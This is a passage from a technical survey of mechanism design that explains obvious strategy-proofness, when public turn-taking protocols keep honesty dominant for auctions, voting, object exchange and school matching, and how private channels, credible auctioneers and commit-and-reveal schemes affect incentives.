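In a public turn-taking protocol, one participant speaks at a time and everyone sees every message, which gives later speakers the most freedom to react. If they are rational and the rule is non-bossy, an honest early speaker often loses nothing. But DSIC requires honesty to be the best strategy however later speakers behave, even if they are spiteful, and few rules meet this requirement in a public protocol. Theorists know a good deal about which rules do, because dominance in these protocols is equivalent to obvious strategy-proofness, which they have studied for many kinds of rules.

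### Obvious dominance

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed the standard to explain why people play their dominant strategy more often in an ascending auction than in a sealed-bid one. Take a participant $i$ with a prescribed strategy $s$ and a deviation $d$. The two plans part at an information set $I$ if $i$ can reach $I$ under either of them and they send different messages there for the first time. Let $U_i(s, b \mid h)$ be $i$'s utility when play continues from point $h$, $i$ follows $s$ and the others play $b$. Then $s$ is obviously dominant if, for every deviation $d$ and every information set $I$ where the two plans part,

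$$\min_{h \in I,\; b} U_i(s, b \mid h) \;\ge\; \max_{h \in I,\; c} U_i(d, c \mid h).$$

The left side is $i$'s worst possible outcome from following the prescription, and the right side is $i$'s best possible outcome from deviating. The others' strategies may differ between the two sides. A protocol is obviously strategy-proof (OSP) if every type's prescribed strategy is obviously dominant. A rule with its payments is OSP-implementable if some OSP protocol implements it.

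Every OSP protocol is DSIC. If a participant's deviation changes the result while the others play the same way, the two paths must separate at an information set where the participant first departs from the prescribed strategy. OSP requires that the best possible result from deviating there be no better for the participant than the worst possible result from following the strategy, so the deviation cannot produce a gain.

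The standard example of an OSP protocol is the ascending clock auction. As the price rises, the auctioneer asks the remaining bidders in turn at each price whether they stay or leave. The last bidder left wins and pays the last price they accepted. Suppose the price rises by 3 at a time and a bidder values the item at 10, so the prescription is to stay at 9 and leave at 12. This meets the OSP condition both below and above the bidder's value. At 9, the worst result of staying is to lose the item later, which yields 0, the same as leaving. At 12, leaving yields 0, and staying cannot yield more because winning would cost more than the item is worth.

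A sealed bid of 10 fails the test because its worst outcome is to lose and yield 0, while a bid of 11 could win the item for nothing, a gain of 10. Bidding 10 is still dominant, since it would also have won against those low rival bids, but the test compares worst with best and does not hold the rival bids fixed.

Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in every game that looks the same to the participant, meaning that they face the same choices and the same results are possible after each choice. The sealed-bid and serial second-price auctions look the same to the first bidder, who in both names a number and then either wins at a price no higher than that number or loses. Honesty is not dominant in the serial auction, so it cannot be obviously dominant in the sealed-bid one.

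### Why the two standards coincide in public

Ron proves that in a public turn-taking protocol, a strategy is dominant if and only if it is obviously dominant. An obviously dominant strategy is dominant in every protocol. For the converse, suppose Alice's prescribed strategy is not obviously dominant. Then at some information set, the best possible result of deviating is better than the worst possible result of following the strategy. Since Alice can see every earlier message, this information set is a single node of the tree.

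The others can therefore combine the play that leads to each of these two results, as Bob does in the serial auction, so that she gets the worse result if she follows her prescribed strategy and the better one if she deviates. Her strategy is then not dominant either.

The others can do this only if they see Alice's message and do not speak at the same moment. In the sealed-bid auction, if Alice values the item at 8, she gets her worst result from an honest bid when Bob bids 9, and her best result from a bid of 9 when he bids 0. Bob has no strategy that produces both results, because he submits one bid without seeing hers.

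The equivalence also means that the word "obvious" adds nothing in public protocols. It can even mislead, because an obviously dominant strategy may be hard to find. In *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, Zhang (2026) points out that if White has a winning strategy in chess, it is obviously dominant because its worst result is a win.

Zhang also gives an example of the opposite kind, in which two players each pick a number from 0 to 10 and receive their own number plus 11 times the other's. If they pick at the same time, 10 is the dominant choice, and comparing neighbouring numbers makes it easy to find because each step up adds exactly 1 to the player's payoff. But 10 is not obviously dominant, and no dominant-strategy protocol with the same outcomes is OSP. If the players pick in turn, the second can reply to 10 with 0 and to 0 with 10, so the first player receives 10 for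 picking 10 and 110 for picking 0. Comparing the worst case of one choice with the best case of another therefore shows exactly whether a player is safe from replies, but it is a poor measure of how easy this game is.

### The gradual revelation principle

Ron's result tells a designer whether a given public protocol is DSIC. To find out which rules have such a protocol at all, the designer also needs to know that OSP protocols never depend on secrecy. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, prove this as part of their gradual revelation principle. If any OSP protocol implements a rule, then so does an OSP protocol with these properties:

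- Participants speak one at a time and see every earlier message.
- Each message narrows down the set of types the speaker might have, and honest speakers always choose the set that contains their own type.
- Nobody speaks twice in a row or at a point with only one possible message.
- Speakers who can settle their own result do so at once and disclose their type completely.

Making messages public preserves obvious dominance, which does not depend on secrecy. If the designer shows Alice the earlier messages, she compares the worst result of following her strategy with the best result of deviating over fewer points than before. The worst result therefore cannot get worse, and the best cannot get better. If the designer shows Alice's message to Bob, he can reply differently to an honest message and a false one, but her comparison already allowed for different replies.

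A strategy-proof rule therefore has a DSIC public turn-taking protocol if and only if it is OSP-implementable. Ron's result shows that any DSIC public turn-taking protocol is OSP. Conversely, the gradual revelation principle turns any OSP protocol for the rule into a public turn-taking protocol that is also OSP, and therefore DSIC. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2024), in *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition*, credit this equivalence for rules to a 2020 paper by Mackenzie.

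In the gradual form, the condition becomes an inequality between types. Let $t$ and $t'$ be two combinations of types that lead to the same point, where participant $i$ speaks, and suppose that $t_i$ and $t_i'$ send different messages there. The protocol is OSP exactly when, in all such cases,

$$v_i(t_i, f(t)) - p_i(t) \;\ge\; v_i(t_i, f(t')) - p_i(t').$$

Strategy-proofness requires this only when the others have the same types on both sides.

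The inequality gives a simple way to prove that a rule has no OSP protocol. When the first participant whose message depends on their type speaks, every combination of types is still possible. If the inequality forces each participant, in that position, to send the same message whatever their type, nobody can be the first to disclose anything, so a rule that depends on the types has no OSP protocol. A few types per participant are enough for the proof, because an OSP protocol would still be OSP if the designer excluded the others.

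### Which rules pass

The table lists the main cases.

| Decision | Has a DSIC public turn-taking protocol | Strategy-proof, but has none |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions | Second-price rule for one item | Separate second-price rules for two items |
| Allocating objects | Serial dictatorship; top trading cycles with two traders | Top trading cycles with three or more traders |
| Voting | Unanimity; the lowest or highest ideal point | Majority; the median ideal point |
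| School places | Deferred acceptance with acyclic priorities | Deferred acceptance in general |

The second-price rule for one item is on the list because a clock auction implements it. Li shows that when a rule only decides who is in and who is out, such as which bidders receive a unit, every pruned OSP protocol is a "personal-clock auction". In the usual version, each bidder faces their own price, which can only rise, at a rate that may depend on what the others do. Bidders who leave receive a fixed payment, normally zero. In the reverse version, which suits suppliers competing for a contract, the fee on offer falls until too few suppliers are willing to stay.

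In a serial dictatorship, participants choose objects in a fixed order. If they take turns picking, each gets the best object still available, so no deviation can do better. If they all submit complete rankings at once, honesty is still dominant but not obviously dominant, because a participant who swaps their first two choices might get the second, while an honest ranking might get them only the third.

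### Votes and public projects

In a majority vote among three people who vote in turn, the first voter cannot decide the outcome alone. If Alice votes honestly, the other two may both vote against her, and if she votes against her own wishes, they may both vote for what she wants, so honest voting is not a dominant strategy. Bade and Gonczarowski show that unanimity is the only supermajority rule between two options for which a protocol of this kind keeps truthfulness dominant. More generally, when either option can win, truthfulness stays dominant only if people speak in turn and each can either impose one particular option or pass, until someone has a free choice between the two.

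Median voting fails for the same reason. Suppose Alice wants a tax of 5 and speaks first among three voters. The other two could both name 0 if she says 5, and both name 5 if she says anything else, so she gets the tax she wants only by lying. Because the median rule is non-bossy, Schummer and Velez's theorems imply that she has no reason to lie if the later voters are rational and the theorems' condition on types holds, but they don't cover voters who respond like these two.

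A public protocol can keep truthfulness a dominant strategy if the rule chooses the lowest ideal tax instead of the median. The chair starts at the lowest possible rate, asks everyone whether to stop, and raises the rate by one point if nobody says yes, repeating this until someone does. If Alice wants 5 and lets the chair continue at 4, the result will be 4 or 5, whereas stopping would have fixed it at 4.

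When preferences are single-peaked, meaning that people like a rate less the further it lies from their ideal in either direction, Bade and Gonczarowski find that all passing rules that respect unanimity are "dictatorships with safeguards against extremism". One person chooses freely within a central range but needs the consent of others for anything outside it, and of more people the more extreme the choice. (If the options are whole numbers, the rule can also include a separate vote between two neighbouring options.)

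The rule for public projects with Clarke taxes also has no OSP protocol, but for a different reason. Li proves that in an OSP protocol, no group can deviate in a way that benefits all its members, because the first member to deviate would have to gain, which the worst-best comparison rules out. Suppose three residents would share a cost of 300 equally and value the project at 110, 110 and 50. If they report truthfully, the total is 270 and the project does not go ahead. If the first two both report 200, it does. Neither of them pays a tax, since the project would still go ahead if either one's report were left out, so each gains 10.

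### Trading objects

With two traders, top trading cycles passes, since asking for a swap brings at worst one's own object, and refusing brings the same.

Li proves that no such protocol for top trading cycles keeps truthfulness dominant with three or more participants. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each own a house and like their own least, so that each one's type is a preference between the other two houses. Alice speaks first and likes Bob's house best. If she says so, Bob and Carol may turn out to want each other's houses, and their swap leaves Alice with her own. If she asks for Carol's house, Carol may want hers, and Alice gets her second choice. Since lying could get her a better house, truthfulness is dominant only if her two types send the same message. The same is true of Bob and Carol, so nobody can be the first to reveal a preference.

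Ma proved in 1994 that, on unrestricted preferences, top trading cycles is the only strategy-proof rule that is both efficient and individually rational, meaning that nobody ends up with something worse than their own object. Since top trading cycles is not OSP on these preferences, Liu and Zeng (2026), in *Equity in Obviously Strategy-Proof Exchange*, conclude that no OSP rule is both efficient and individually rational.

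The two properties become compatible with OSP if the houses have a natural order, such as size, and preferences are single-peaked along it. Bade's Crawler rule (2019) checks the owners from the smallest house upwards. The first owner whose favourite is their own house or a smaller one takes it. If it is a smaller one, its owner and the owners of any houses between the two each move up to the next larger house. The rule then repeats with the remaining owners. Suppose Alice owns the small house and wants the large one, Bob owns the medium house and wants the small one, and Carol owns the large house and wants the medium one. Bob takes the small house, and Alice moves up to the medium one. Carol then takes the medium house, and Alice moves up to the large one.

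Liu and Zeng show that moving to OSP sacrifices some fairness even here. Suppose that, setting aside everyone who prefers to keep their own house, the others' first choices fall on just two houses. The owners of these two must want each other's, so under top trading cycles they swap and both get their favourite. With four or more traders, no efficient and individually rational OSP rule always gives both owners their favourite. Liu and Zeng's rule, Designator, guarantees that at least one of them gets it. They also consider a weaker requirement, that someone whose house all the others want most gets their favourite. For a broad class of preference domains, efficient and individually rational OSP rules can meet even this requirement only if preferences are single-peaked.

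Bade and Gonczarowski find that if nobody owns a house at the start, the efficient OSP rules all take the form of a barter in which at most two people at a time own the houses on offer. Each owner can leave with one of their houses, or the two can swap. Others may "lurk", which means that they could already take any house in some set except one, but wait in case nobody with a claim to the remaining house chooses it.

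### Places in schools

Deferred acceptance generally fails too. Suppose three kindergartens have one place each. X gives priority to Alice, then Bob, then Carol; Y to Bob, then Carol, then Alice; and Z to Carol, then Alice, then Bob. Each family has one of two rankings:

| Family | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Y, X, Z | Z, Y, X |
| Bob | Z, Y, X | X, Z, Y |
| Carol | X, Z, Y | Y, X, Z |

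Suppose Alice is of her first type and speaks first. If she is honest, she may get X, her second choice, because Carol may also want Y most and has priority there. If she claims to be her second type, she applies to Z. Bob and Carol may then both apply to X, where Bob displaces Carol. Carol then applies to Z and displaces Alice, who ends up at Y, her true first choice. Alice's two types must therefore send the same message, and by symmetry so must Bob's and Carol's.

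In *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, Panda and Pramanik (2026) credit Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018) with the general result that deferred acceptance is not obviously strategy-proof (OSP) for the applying side unless the preferences it depends on are acyclic. Troyan (2019) found that a similar condition on priorities determines which versions of top trading cycles are OSP.

### Decisions with several parts

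A single clock auction is OSP, but two in a row may not be. Bade and Gonczarowski consider a bidder who values a bottle of wine at 4, with the price at 3, and who will bid for a violin afterwards. Staying in the wine auction is not obviously dominant, because she may be outbid for both items if she stays but may get the violin for nothing if she leaves.

For two separate second-price rules, no other protocol does better. Suppose Alice values the wine and the violin either at 8 each or at 6 and 0 respectively, and Bob values them either at 7 each or at 0 and 7.

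| First speaker | Honest message, worst result | False message, best result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, who values both at 8 | Bob reports 7 and 7. She wins both for 14 and earns 2. | She reports 6 and 0, and Bob reports 0 and 7. She gets the wine for nothing and earns 8. |
| Bob, who values both at 7 | Alice reports 8 and 8. He earns 0. | He reports 0 and 7, and Alice reports 6 and 0. He gets the violin for nothing and earns 7. |

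Bade and Gonczarowski prove that no obviously strategy-proof (OSP) auction of two or more items maximises total value if losers pay nothing and bidders are additive, meaning that each bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for its items.

Panda and Pramanik find an even sharper restriction in decisions under uncertainty, where a group adopts a plan that specifies an outcome for every possible state of the world. One strategy-proof rule lets Alice choose what happens if the year is wet and Bob what happens if it is dry. Suppose Alice chooses first and likes outcome $a$ best, $c$ almost as much and $b$ least. Bob may choose $b$ for a dry year if she honestly chooses $a$ for a wet one, but $a$ if she chooses $c$. Choosing $c$ could therefore leave her slightly worse off in a wet year and much better off in a dry one. With at least three outcomes, many strategy-proof rules adopt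 a plan whenever everyone ranks it first, but the only OSP rules among them let one person decide everything.

### How close an auction can come to the best allocation

A designer who cannot maximise total value may settle for a guaranteed share of the maximum. One simple option is to sell all $m$ items as a single bundle in an ascending auction. The winner values the bundle at least as much as any other bidder. With $n$ bidders, the best allocation divides the items among at most $\min(m,n)$ of them, and none of these bidders values their share more than the winner values the whole bundle. The auction therefore achieves at least $1/\min(m,n)$ of the highest possible total value.

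Ron proves that no deterministic OSP auction guarantees more for additive bidders or for unit-demand bidders, who value a bundle at the value of their favourite item in it. The result assumes that honest bidders never lose money and that the auctioneer never pays them, and it holds even with unlimited communication. With ten bidders and ten items, the best guarantee is 10% of the maximum. One round of sealed bids with VCG payments achieves 100%, and for these bidders the messages and calculations are short.

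The proof idea is easiest to see in a related case that Ron also settles, with two identical items and two bidders. Each bidder either wants one item and values it at 1 or 5, or wants both and values the pair at 4 or 16 and a single item at nothing. Suppose an OSP auction always secured more than half of the maximum. Ignoring the type that values the pair at 4, let Alice be the first bidder whose message depends on which of the other three types she has. Suppose she wants one item and values it at 5.

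- If she is honest, Bob may want both items at 16. He must then get them, because 5 is less than half of 16, and she earns 0.
- If she claims to want one item at 1, Bob may have the same type. Each must then get an item, and she pays at most 1, so she earns at least 4.
- If she claims to want both at 16, Bob may want one at 1. She must then win both. She pays at most 4, because a bidder who valued the pair at 4 would also have to win it, and the same bundle must have the same price. She earns at least 1.

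Either lie can earn Alice more than the worst result of honesty, so she must send the same message for all three types. The same applies to Bob, so the auction can never tell the three types apart. But it must, because a bidder who wants both items at 16 has to win them against one who wants a single item at 1, whichever bidder is Alice. For additive and unit-demand bidders, Ron's proof follows the same plan but compares four types per bidder.

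The range of values and the payments matter a great deal, as one exception shows. Suppose bidders are additive and value each item at 0, 3 or 8. The auctioneer offers every item at a price of 3. In the first round, the bidders take turns taking the items they value at 8. In the second, they take any remaining items they value at 3. Each item goes to someone who values it most. A bidder earns 5 on each item taken in the first round and nothing on those taken in the second, whatever the others do later, so honesty is an obviously dominant strategy.

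With second-price payments, the same allocation would fail even for these values. If Alice and Bob both value the wine and the violin at 8, competition leaves each with a profit of 0. If Alice instead claims to want only the wine and Bob claims to want only the violin, each pays nothing for the item they get.

### Groups whose members speak at the same time

Arribillaga and colleagues define a range of standards between strategy-proofness and OSP by dividing the participants into groups. When Alice compares honesty with a deviation, she takes the strategies of her own group as given, but expects the worst from outsiders if she is honest and the best from them if she deviates. If everyone belongs to one group, the standard is strategy-proofness, and if each participant is a group of one, it is OSP. A rule that meets the standard for one division into groups still meets it if the designer merges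 groups.

Arribillaga and colleagues prove a counterpart of Ron's equivalence for protocols in which groups take turns, the members of each group speak at the same time, and everyone learns the messages after each turn. If honesty is dominant in such a protocol, it is also obviously dominant with respect to these groups. The proof again splices the strategies of participants outside Alice's group, who have heard her message before they speak, but it cannot splice those of her own group, who speak at the same time as she does.

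In their example, five people in three groups choose between $x$ and $y$. The groups are Alice and Bob, Carol alone, and Dan and Eve. Alice and Bob vote first, and if they agree, their choice wins. If only Alice votes for $x$, Carol decides. If only Bob votes for $x$, Dan and Eve vote, and $x$ wins if they both vote for it. Otherwise $y$ wins.

Suppose Alice wants $x$. If Bob votes for $x$, her honest vote guarantees $x$. If he votes for $y$, a false vote would guarantee $y$. Honesty is therefore at least as good in both cases, whatever the other three do. But if Bob voted after hearing her, he could vote for the opposite of whatever she chose. Carol might then choose $y$ if Alice had voted for $x$, while Dan and Eve might choose $x$ if she had voted for $y$, so Alice would do better by lying. The rule is not OSP, so no other public turn-taking protocol would make honesty dominant either.

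Arribillaga and colleagues extend the idea to committees that vote one after another, each with a quota. If more members than the quota vote for $x$, $x$ wins, and if fewer do, $y$ wins. If the number equals the quota, the decision passes to the next committee, or $y$ wins if there are no committees left. With a single committee of three and a quota of one, this is ordinary majority voting, which is DSIC when the members vote at the same time but not when they speak in turn.

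## Private messages, simultaneous moves and whom participants must trust

Majority voting is DSIC when everyone votes at once because nobody can react to a vote they have not seen. For the same reason, participants who send messages one after another can keep their dominant strategies if they cannot see each other's messages.

### Private lines

Suppose the auctioneer in the serial second-price auction phones Alice for her bid and then phones Bob for his, without telling him what she bid. Bob still bids second, but he cannot base his bid on Alice's. This is strategically equivalent to the sealed-bid auction, so bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy for both bidders.

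The same holds in longer protocols if nothing the others learn before they speak depends on Alice's messages. They then send the same messages whether or not she is honest, whatever strategies they use. If the protocol is pruned, some combination of types $t_{-i}$ would send these messages. Alice therefore faces the same $t_{-i}$ in both cases, and strategy-proofness makes honesty her best choice.

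A private line does not help if the auctioneer's questions reveal Alice's messages. Suppose ties go to Alice, and the auctioneer tries to save time by asking Bob only whether he bids more than $a$, where $a$ is her bid. If he says yes, he wins and pays $a$. If he says no, he states his bid and she pays it. Bob learns Alice's bid from the question, so he can say yes when $a$ is 8, and otherwise say no and bid 1. If she values the item at 8, she again earns 0 by bidding honestly and 7 by bidding 9.

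Dobzinski and colleagues assume in their results that everyone sees every message. They point out that with private channels, participants have to trust both the channel and the centre not to leak. They knew of only one mechanism with little communication that benefits from private channels, Yair Bartal, Rica Gonen and Noam Nisan's auction of several copies of each item. This auction has dominant strategies over private channels but not when messages are public.

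### Sealed reports and live answers

Many protocols consist of a series of questions about the participants' types. Haupt and Hitzig (2021), in *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, describe two ways to read such a protocol. On the "communication" reading, the designer puts each question to a participant, who answers it live. On the "access" reading, the participants have already submitted their information, and the designer looks up only what is needed to answer each question. The information could be in a database that records every access, or in sealed envelopes that the designer returns unopened if they aren't needed. Haupt and Hitzig treat the two readings as equivalent for studying privacy but note that the strategic considerations differ.

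Whether honesty is dominant can depend on which reading we choose. In the telephone auction above, Bob can say yes to "more than 8?" and no to "more than 7?" if he answers live. If he has already handed in a sealed bid of 5, the auctioneer finds that both answers are no. On the access reading, participants are like people who report to the centre in the revelation principle, so honesty is dominant whenever the rule is strategy-proof, regardless of the number and order of the questions.

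Sealing the answers is not enough, because Bob can write replies in advance that depend on Alice's bid. Suppose he fills in a separate envelope for each question that her bid might lead to, and one more with his own bid. He could put "yes" in the envelope for 8, "no" in the envelopes for the other questions, and a bid of 1 in the last. The auctioneer opens only the envelopes that Alice's bid calls for, so she is harmed exactly as she was by his live answers. The designer can prevent this by asking for reports in a form that always describes a single type. For instance, if the envelopes hold the binary digits of Bob's bid, any digits he writes make up one number.

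Sealed reports can preserve both dominant-strategy truthfulness and privacy, but they do not save the participants any work. In a combinatorial auction, bidders would still have to write down a value for every bundle, even if the auctioneer read only a few. Asking questions during the protocol avoids this work, but the designer then has to control what each question reveals.

### Two rounds with nothing left to punish

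A protocol with live answers over several public rounds can also be DSIC, provided that the others cannot affect a participant's result after hearing from that participant. Dobzinski and colleagues construct an auction with this property. In a small version, Alice can win one of four paintings and Bob one of four sculptures. Each values every item at a whole number from 1 to 6.

Four paintings form six possible pairs, and so do four sculptures, so a number from 1 to 6 can identify a pair. Alice's value for the first sculpture, which she cannot win, determines which two sculptures Bob can choose from. Bob's value for the first painting, which he cannot win, determines which two paintings Alice can choose from. Each receives the item they value more in their pair and pays nothing.

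The protocol has two rounds:

1. Alice and Bob announce the two selecting values at the same time.
2. Each names the item they prefer from the pair that the other has selected.

If Bob announces 5, and this stands for the second and fourth paintings, Alice takes the one she likes better. Her own first message affects only which sculptures Bob can choose from. Bob's first message affects her, but he sends it before he has heard anything, and his second message decides only which sculpture he gets. He therefore cannot reward or punish her for what she said, and honesty is dominant for both.

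The first round must be simultaneous. Otherwise, Bob could wait to hear Alice's number and then choose his own to select her two least favourite paintings if her number was honest and her two favourites if it was not. In the second round, they could speak in either order.

The second round makes the messages shorter. A number from 1 to 6 takes three bits and a choice between two items takes one, so the protocol uses eight bits in all. In a single round, each would have to provide an answer for every possible pair, which amounts to ranking four items. With 24 rankings and six numbers, there are 144 possible reports, so each person needs eight bits and the total is 16. (The gap widens quickly as the number of items grows.)

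Dominance leaves much less room for later rounds when bidders have general valuations, meaning that they may value bundles in any way as long as extra items never make a bundle worth less. For these bidders, Dobzinski and colleagues prove that every DSIC auction with public messages and no useless messages is "semi-simultaneous". When a bidder first discloses anything, at most one of their possible messages, the "special" one, can postpone the decision on what they get and pay, holding fixed what the others say at that moment. After any other message, the bidder can end up only with bundles that they could already guarantee themselves at that point, whatever the others did later, and only at the lowest available price.

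An ascending auction for all the items as one bundle fits this description. "Stay in" is the special message, while "leave" settles the bidder's result. In another example, the seller offers a bidder one item at a price of 1. Declining is the special message. After declining, the bidder later sees prices for bundles of the other items and can still buy the first item for 1. Without the repeated offer, a bidder willing to pay 1 for that item might regret waiting for the other prices.

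The proof uses splicing. Suppose that after one message Alice may get a bottle of wine for 3 or get nothing, depending on what the others do, and that after a different message she may get a violin for 3 or get nothing. General valuations include a type that values either item, or both together, at 5 and everything else at 0. Whichever message this type sends, the others can act so that she gets nothing but would have got the other item for 3 if she had sent the other message. She therefore has no dominant strategy, so no DSIC auction contains both messages.

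### One auction under three disclosure rules

*An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* (Ausubel, 2004) shows how much can depend on disclosure when an auction's other rules stay the same. In its setting, an auctioneer sells several identical items, such as spectrum licences, to bidders who value each additional item no more than the one before. The auctioneer raises the price in steps, and at each price the bidders say how many items they want. They may reduce this number but not increase it.

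Bidders win items during the auction, as soon as their rivals want too few to take the whole supply. If $M$ items are for sale and bidder $j$ currently wants $x_j$ of them, then bidder $i$ has won, or "clinched",

$$C_i = \max\Big(0,\; M - \sum_{j \ne i} x_j\Big)$$

items so far, and pays for each the price at which they clinched it. In Ausubel's main example, five licences are for sale and bidder A wants three. At a price of \$65 million, A's rivals want only four between them, so A clinches one licence. They want three at \$75 million and two at \$85 million, so A gets a second and a third licence at these prices and pays \$225 million in total. These are the VCG payments.

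Since $x_i$ does not appear in the formula, bidder $i$ cannot make an item cheaper by asking for fewer, unless the rivals react. Ausubel compares three rules for what they can react to:

| What bidders learn during the auction | Is honesty an ex post equilibrium? | Is honesty dominant? |
|---|---|---|
| Every bid | Yes | Not in general |
| The total number of items that bidders want | Yes | Not in general |
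| Only that the auction is still open | Yes | Yes |

When bids are visible, a bidder can gain by lying. Suppose two licences are for sale, and Alice values a first licence at 8 and a second at 6. Bob plans to ask for two licences until she asks for only one, and then to ask for one himself. If Alice is honest, she drops to one licence at a price of 6, Bob follows at 7, and she pays 7 and earns 1. If she instead drops to one at a price of 1, Bob follows at 2, and she pays 2 and earns 6.

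If Bob knows only that the auction is still open, he has to decide in advance how many licences he will ask for at each price. Alice then faces fixed prices, and bidding honestly is her best choice. For this to work, the auctioneer must not tell Bob during the auction what he has clinched, because he clinches one licence as soon as Alice drops to the other, and he could infer her move from the news.

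A clock auction for a single item does not need this secrecy, because a bidder who leaves can no longer win anything. But when Alice drops from two licences to one, she still wants the remaining licence, and Bob's reply determines its price.

Honest bidding also depends on the auction's rationing rule, which assigns any items left over when several bidders reduce their demand at the final price. Okamoto (2018), in a comment also titled *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects*, gives a counterexample to the claim that honesty is always an ex post equilibrium and modifies the auction so that it is. Ausubel (2018), in a reply under the same title, accepts the correction and attributes the problem to a misspecified rationing rule. The result for hidden bids needs the same correction, because dominance requires honesty to be best against honest rivals too.

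If the auctioneer shows the bids, Ausubel offers a partial substitute for dominance. He assumes that bidders do not know each other's values and that every possible pattern of decreasing values, up to some limit, has a positive probability. Honest bidding is then the only outcome that survives repeated elimination of weakly dominated strategies. The argument starts at the last possible price, where nobody can react, and works backwards. It rules out Bob's plan only if Alice is confident that Bob is rational, that he believes the same of her, and so on for many steps.

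### An auctioneer who invents bids

Private messages protect Alice from Bob but not from the auctioneer, who sees every message. Once she has bid 8, the auctioneer can claim that a rival bid 9, or 7, and so react to her bid as Bob did in the serial auction.

Akbarpour and Li (2018) study this temptation in *Credible Mechanisms*. Their auctioneer communicates with one bidder at a time and may break the rules as long as nobody can tell. A deviation is safe if everything each bidder sees could also have happened under the rules. For example, a bidder who offers \$100 in a second-price auction and has to pay \$99 cannot rule out that someone else bid \$99. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging an elderly customer his full mail-in bid on every lot, even when it was far above the second-highest bid.

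An auction is credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation. Akbarpour and Li consider auctions that maximise expected revenue when only winners pay and bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution, which must meet a standard regularity condition. No such auction is at once static (meaning that it has only one round), strategy-proof and credible. For each two of these properties, exactly one of the familiar formats has both, with a suitable minimum price:

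| Auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price sealed-bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price sealed-bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so the auctioneer cannot raise the price by exaggerating a rival's bid. An ascending auction is credible because the auctioneer does not know how high the last bidder would go. Suppose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, which makes 5 the best minimum price. Bob leaves at 6, and the auctioneer considers pretending that he is still bidding and asking Alice for 7. Her value is between 6 and 10, so she accepts with probability 3/4. The lie would bring in 5.25 on average, while selling to her now brings in 6 for certain. If she had submitted a sealed bid of 9, the auctioneer could have charged her 9 without risk.

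The two strategy-proof formats also differ in how they protect a bidder from an auctioneer who cheats anyway. In the sealed-bid auction, an honest Alice never pays more than her value, but honesty may no longer be her best choice, because she should bid less if she expects to pay whatever she bids. The ascending auction is obviously strategy-proof, so honesty remains her best choice however her rivals react to her messages, even if the auctioneer invents those rivals and their bids.

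If all bidders announced their bids publicly and simultaneously, the auctioneer could not lie about them. Akbarpour and Li explain that this is rare in practice because bidders often want to hide their values from competitors, and auctioneers keep bids private to make collusion harder.

Credibility concerns only what the auctioneer does within one auction. Texas and other US states alleged in a 2022 complaint, which Haupt and Hitzig quote, that Google encouraged advertisers to bid their true values in its second-price auctions and then used those bids to set personalised minimum prices in later auctions. An advertiser who expects this has a reason to underbid now, even if the auctioneer follows every rule of the current auction.

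### Bidders who refuse to open their bids

Cryptography can replace the auctioneer's promise not to invent or leak bids. In a commit-and-reveal auction, each bidder first publishes a code computed from their bid and a long random number. Nobody can work out the bid from the code, and the bidder cannot later find a different bid that fits it. When all the codes are public, the bidders publish their bids and random numbers. Anyone can then check them against the codes and apply the second-price rule.

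Bidders can no longer change their bids after seeing the others, but they can still refuse to open them. Suppose an unopened bid counts as 1, the lowest allowed bid, and Alice opens her bid before Bob opens his. Bob has committed to a bid of 9 and opens it only if Alice bid 8. Alice's value is 8. If she bids honestly, Bob opens his bid and she loses. If she bids 7, he keeps his bid closed, and she wins, pays 1 and earns 7. Bob now has two possible replies instead of ten, which is still enough for a splice.

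The auction is still EPIC, because an unopened bid has the same effect as an honest bid of 1. Whatever Bob bids, and whether or not he opens it, he gets what some type of his would have got by being honest, so he gains nothing by deviating when Alice is honest. If a single unopened bid instead cancelled the sale, any losing bidder could block it without losing anything.

Many designs require a deposit, which bidders forfeit if they do not open their bids. This makes Bob's plan expensive for him, but it does not make honesty dominant for Alice, because DSIC requires honesty to be optimal against every strategy, including those that hurt the people who use them. Deposits also help against a seller who enters false bids of many sizes and opens only those that raise the price without beating Alice, provided the forfeited money goes to someone other than the seller.

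The designer can restore dominance by making sure that every bid opens whether or not the bidder cooperates. For example, a group of trustees could jointly hold the keys to all the bids. Bob then has no reply to choose, but Alice has to trust the trustees not to open her bid early and show it to him.

### Participants who run the mechanism themselves

Participants can also carry out the rule themselves, without a centre. In the sequential model of Apt and Estévez-Fernández, each player works out the decision from the public announcements, so anyone can detect a false calculation. Later speakers can still react to earlier ones, so the model guarantees only EPIC.

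The problem is harder if nobody has all the information and participants depend on each other for parts of the calculation. Apt and Estévez-Fernández mention 2004 work by David Parkes and Jeffrey Shneidman on running a VCG mechanism with a minimal role for a central planner. In such a distributed mechanism, participants can lie about their types, miscalculate on purpose, or change or drop messages they should pass on. Computer scientists call the mechanism faithful if nobody gains from any of these deviations as long as the others follow the protocol.

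VCG payments leave participant $i$ with the total value of the outcome minus a term $h_i$ that depends only on the others' reports. Participant $i$ therefore wants the group to find the outcome with the highest total value and can be trusted to help look for it. But $i$ would also like to exaggerate the others' values and understate $h_i$, since either would lower $i$'s payment, so the others have to calculate what $i$ owes.

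The public project discussed earlier costs 300, and the three players value it at 60, 70 and 250. The third player owes a Clarke tax of 70, but might report a tax of 0 if no one else calculates it. The first two players can calculate it from their own values and cost shares. They gain nothing by misreporting the tax if the money goes to an outsider, and if each calculates it separately, a false result from one will differ from the other's.

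This arrangement does not make honesty a dominant strategy, because the players who calculate the tax can react to a report just as a dishonest auctioneer can. Suppose the project is worth 250 to the third player, and the first two agree to charge the third a tax of 200 for reporting 250 and nothing for any other report. If the third player reports honestly, they pay a share of 100 plus the tax and lose 50. If they report 240, the project still goes ahead, they pay no tax, and they gain 150.

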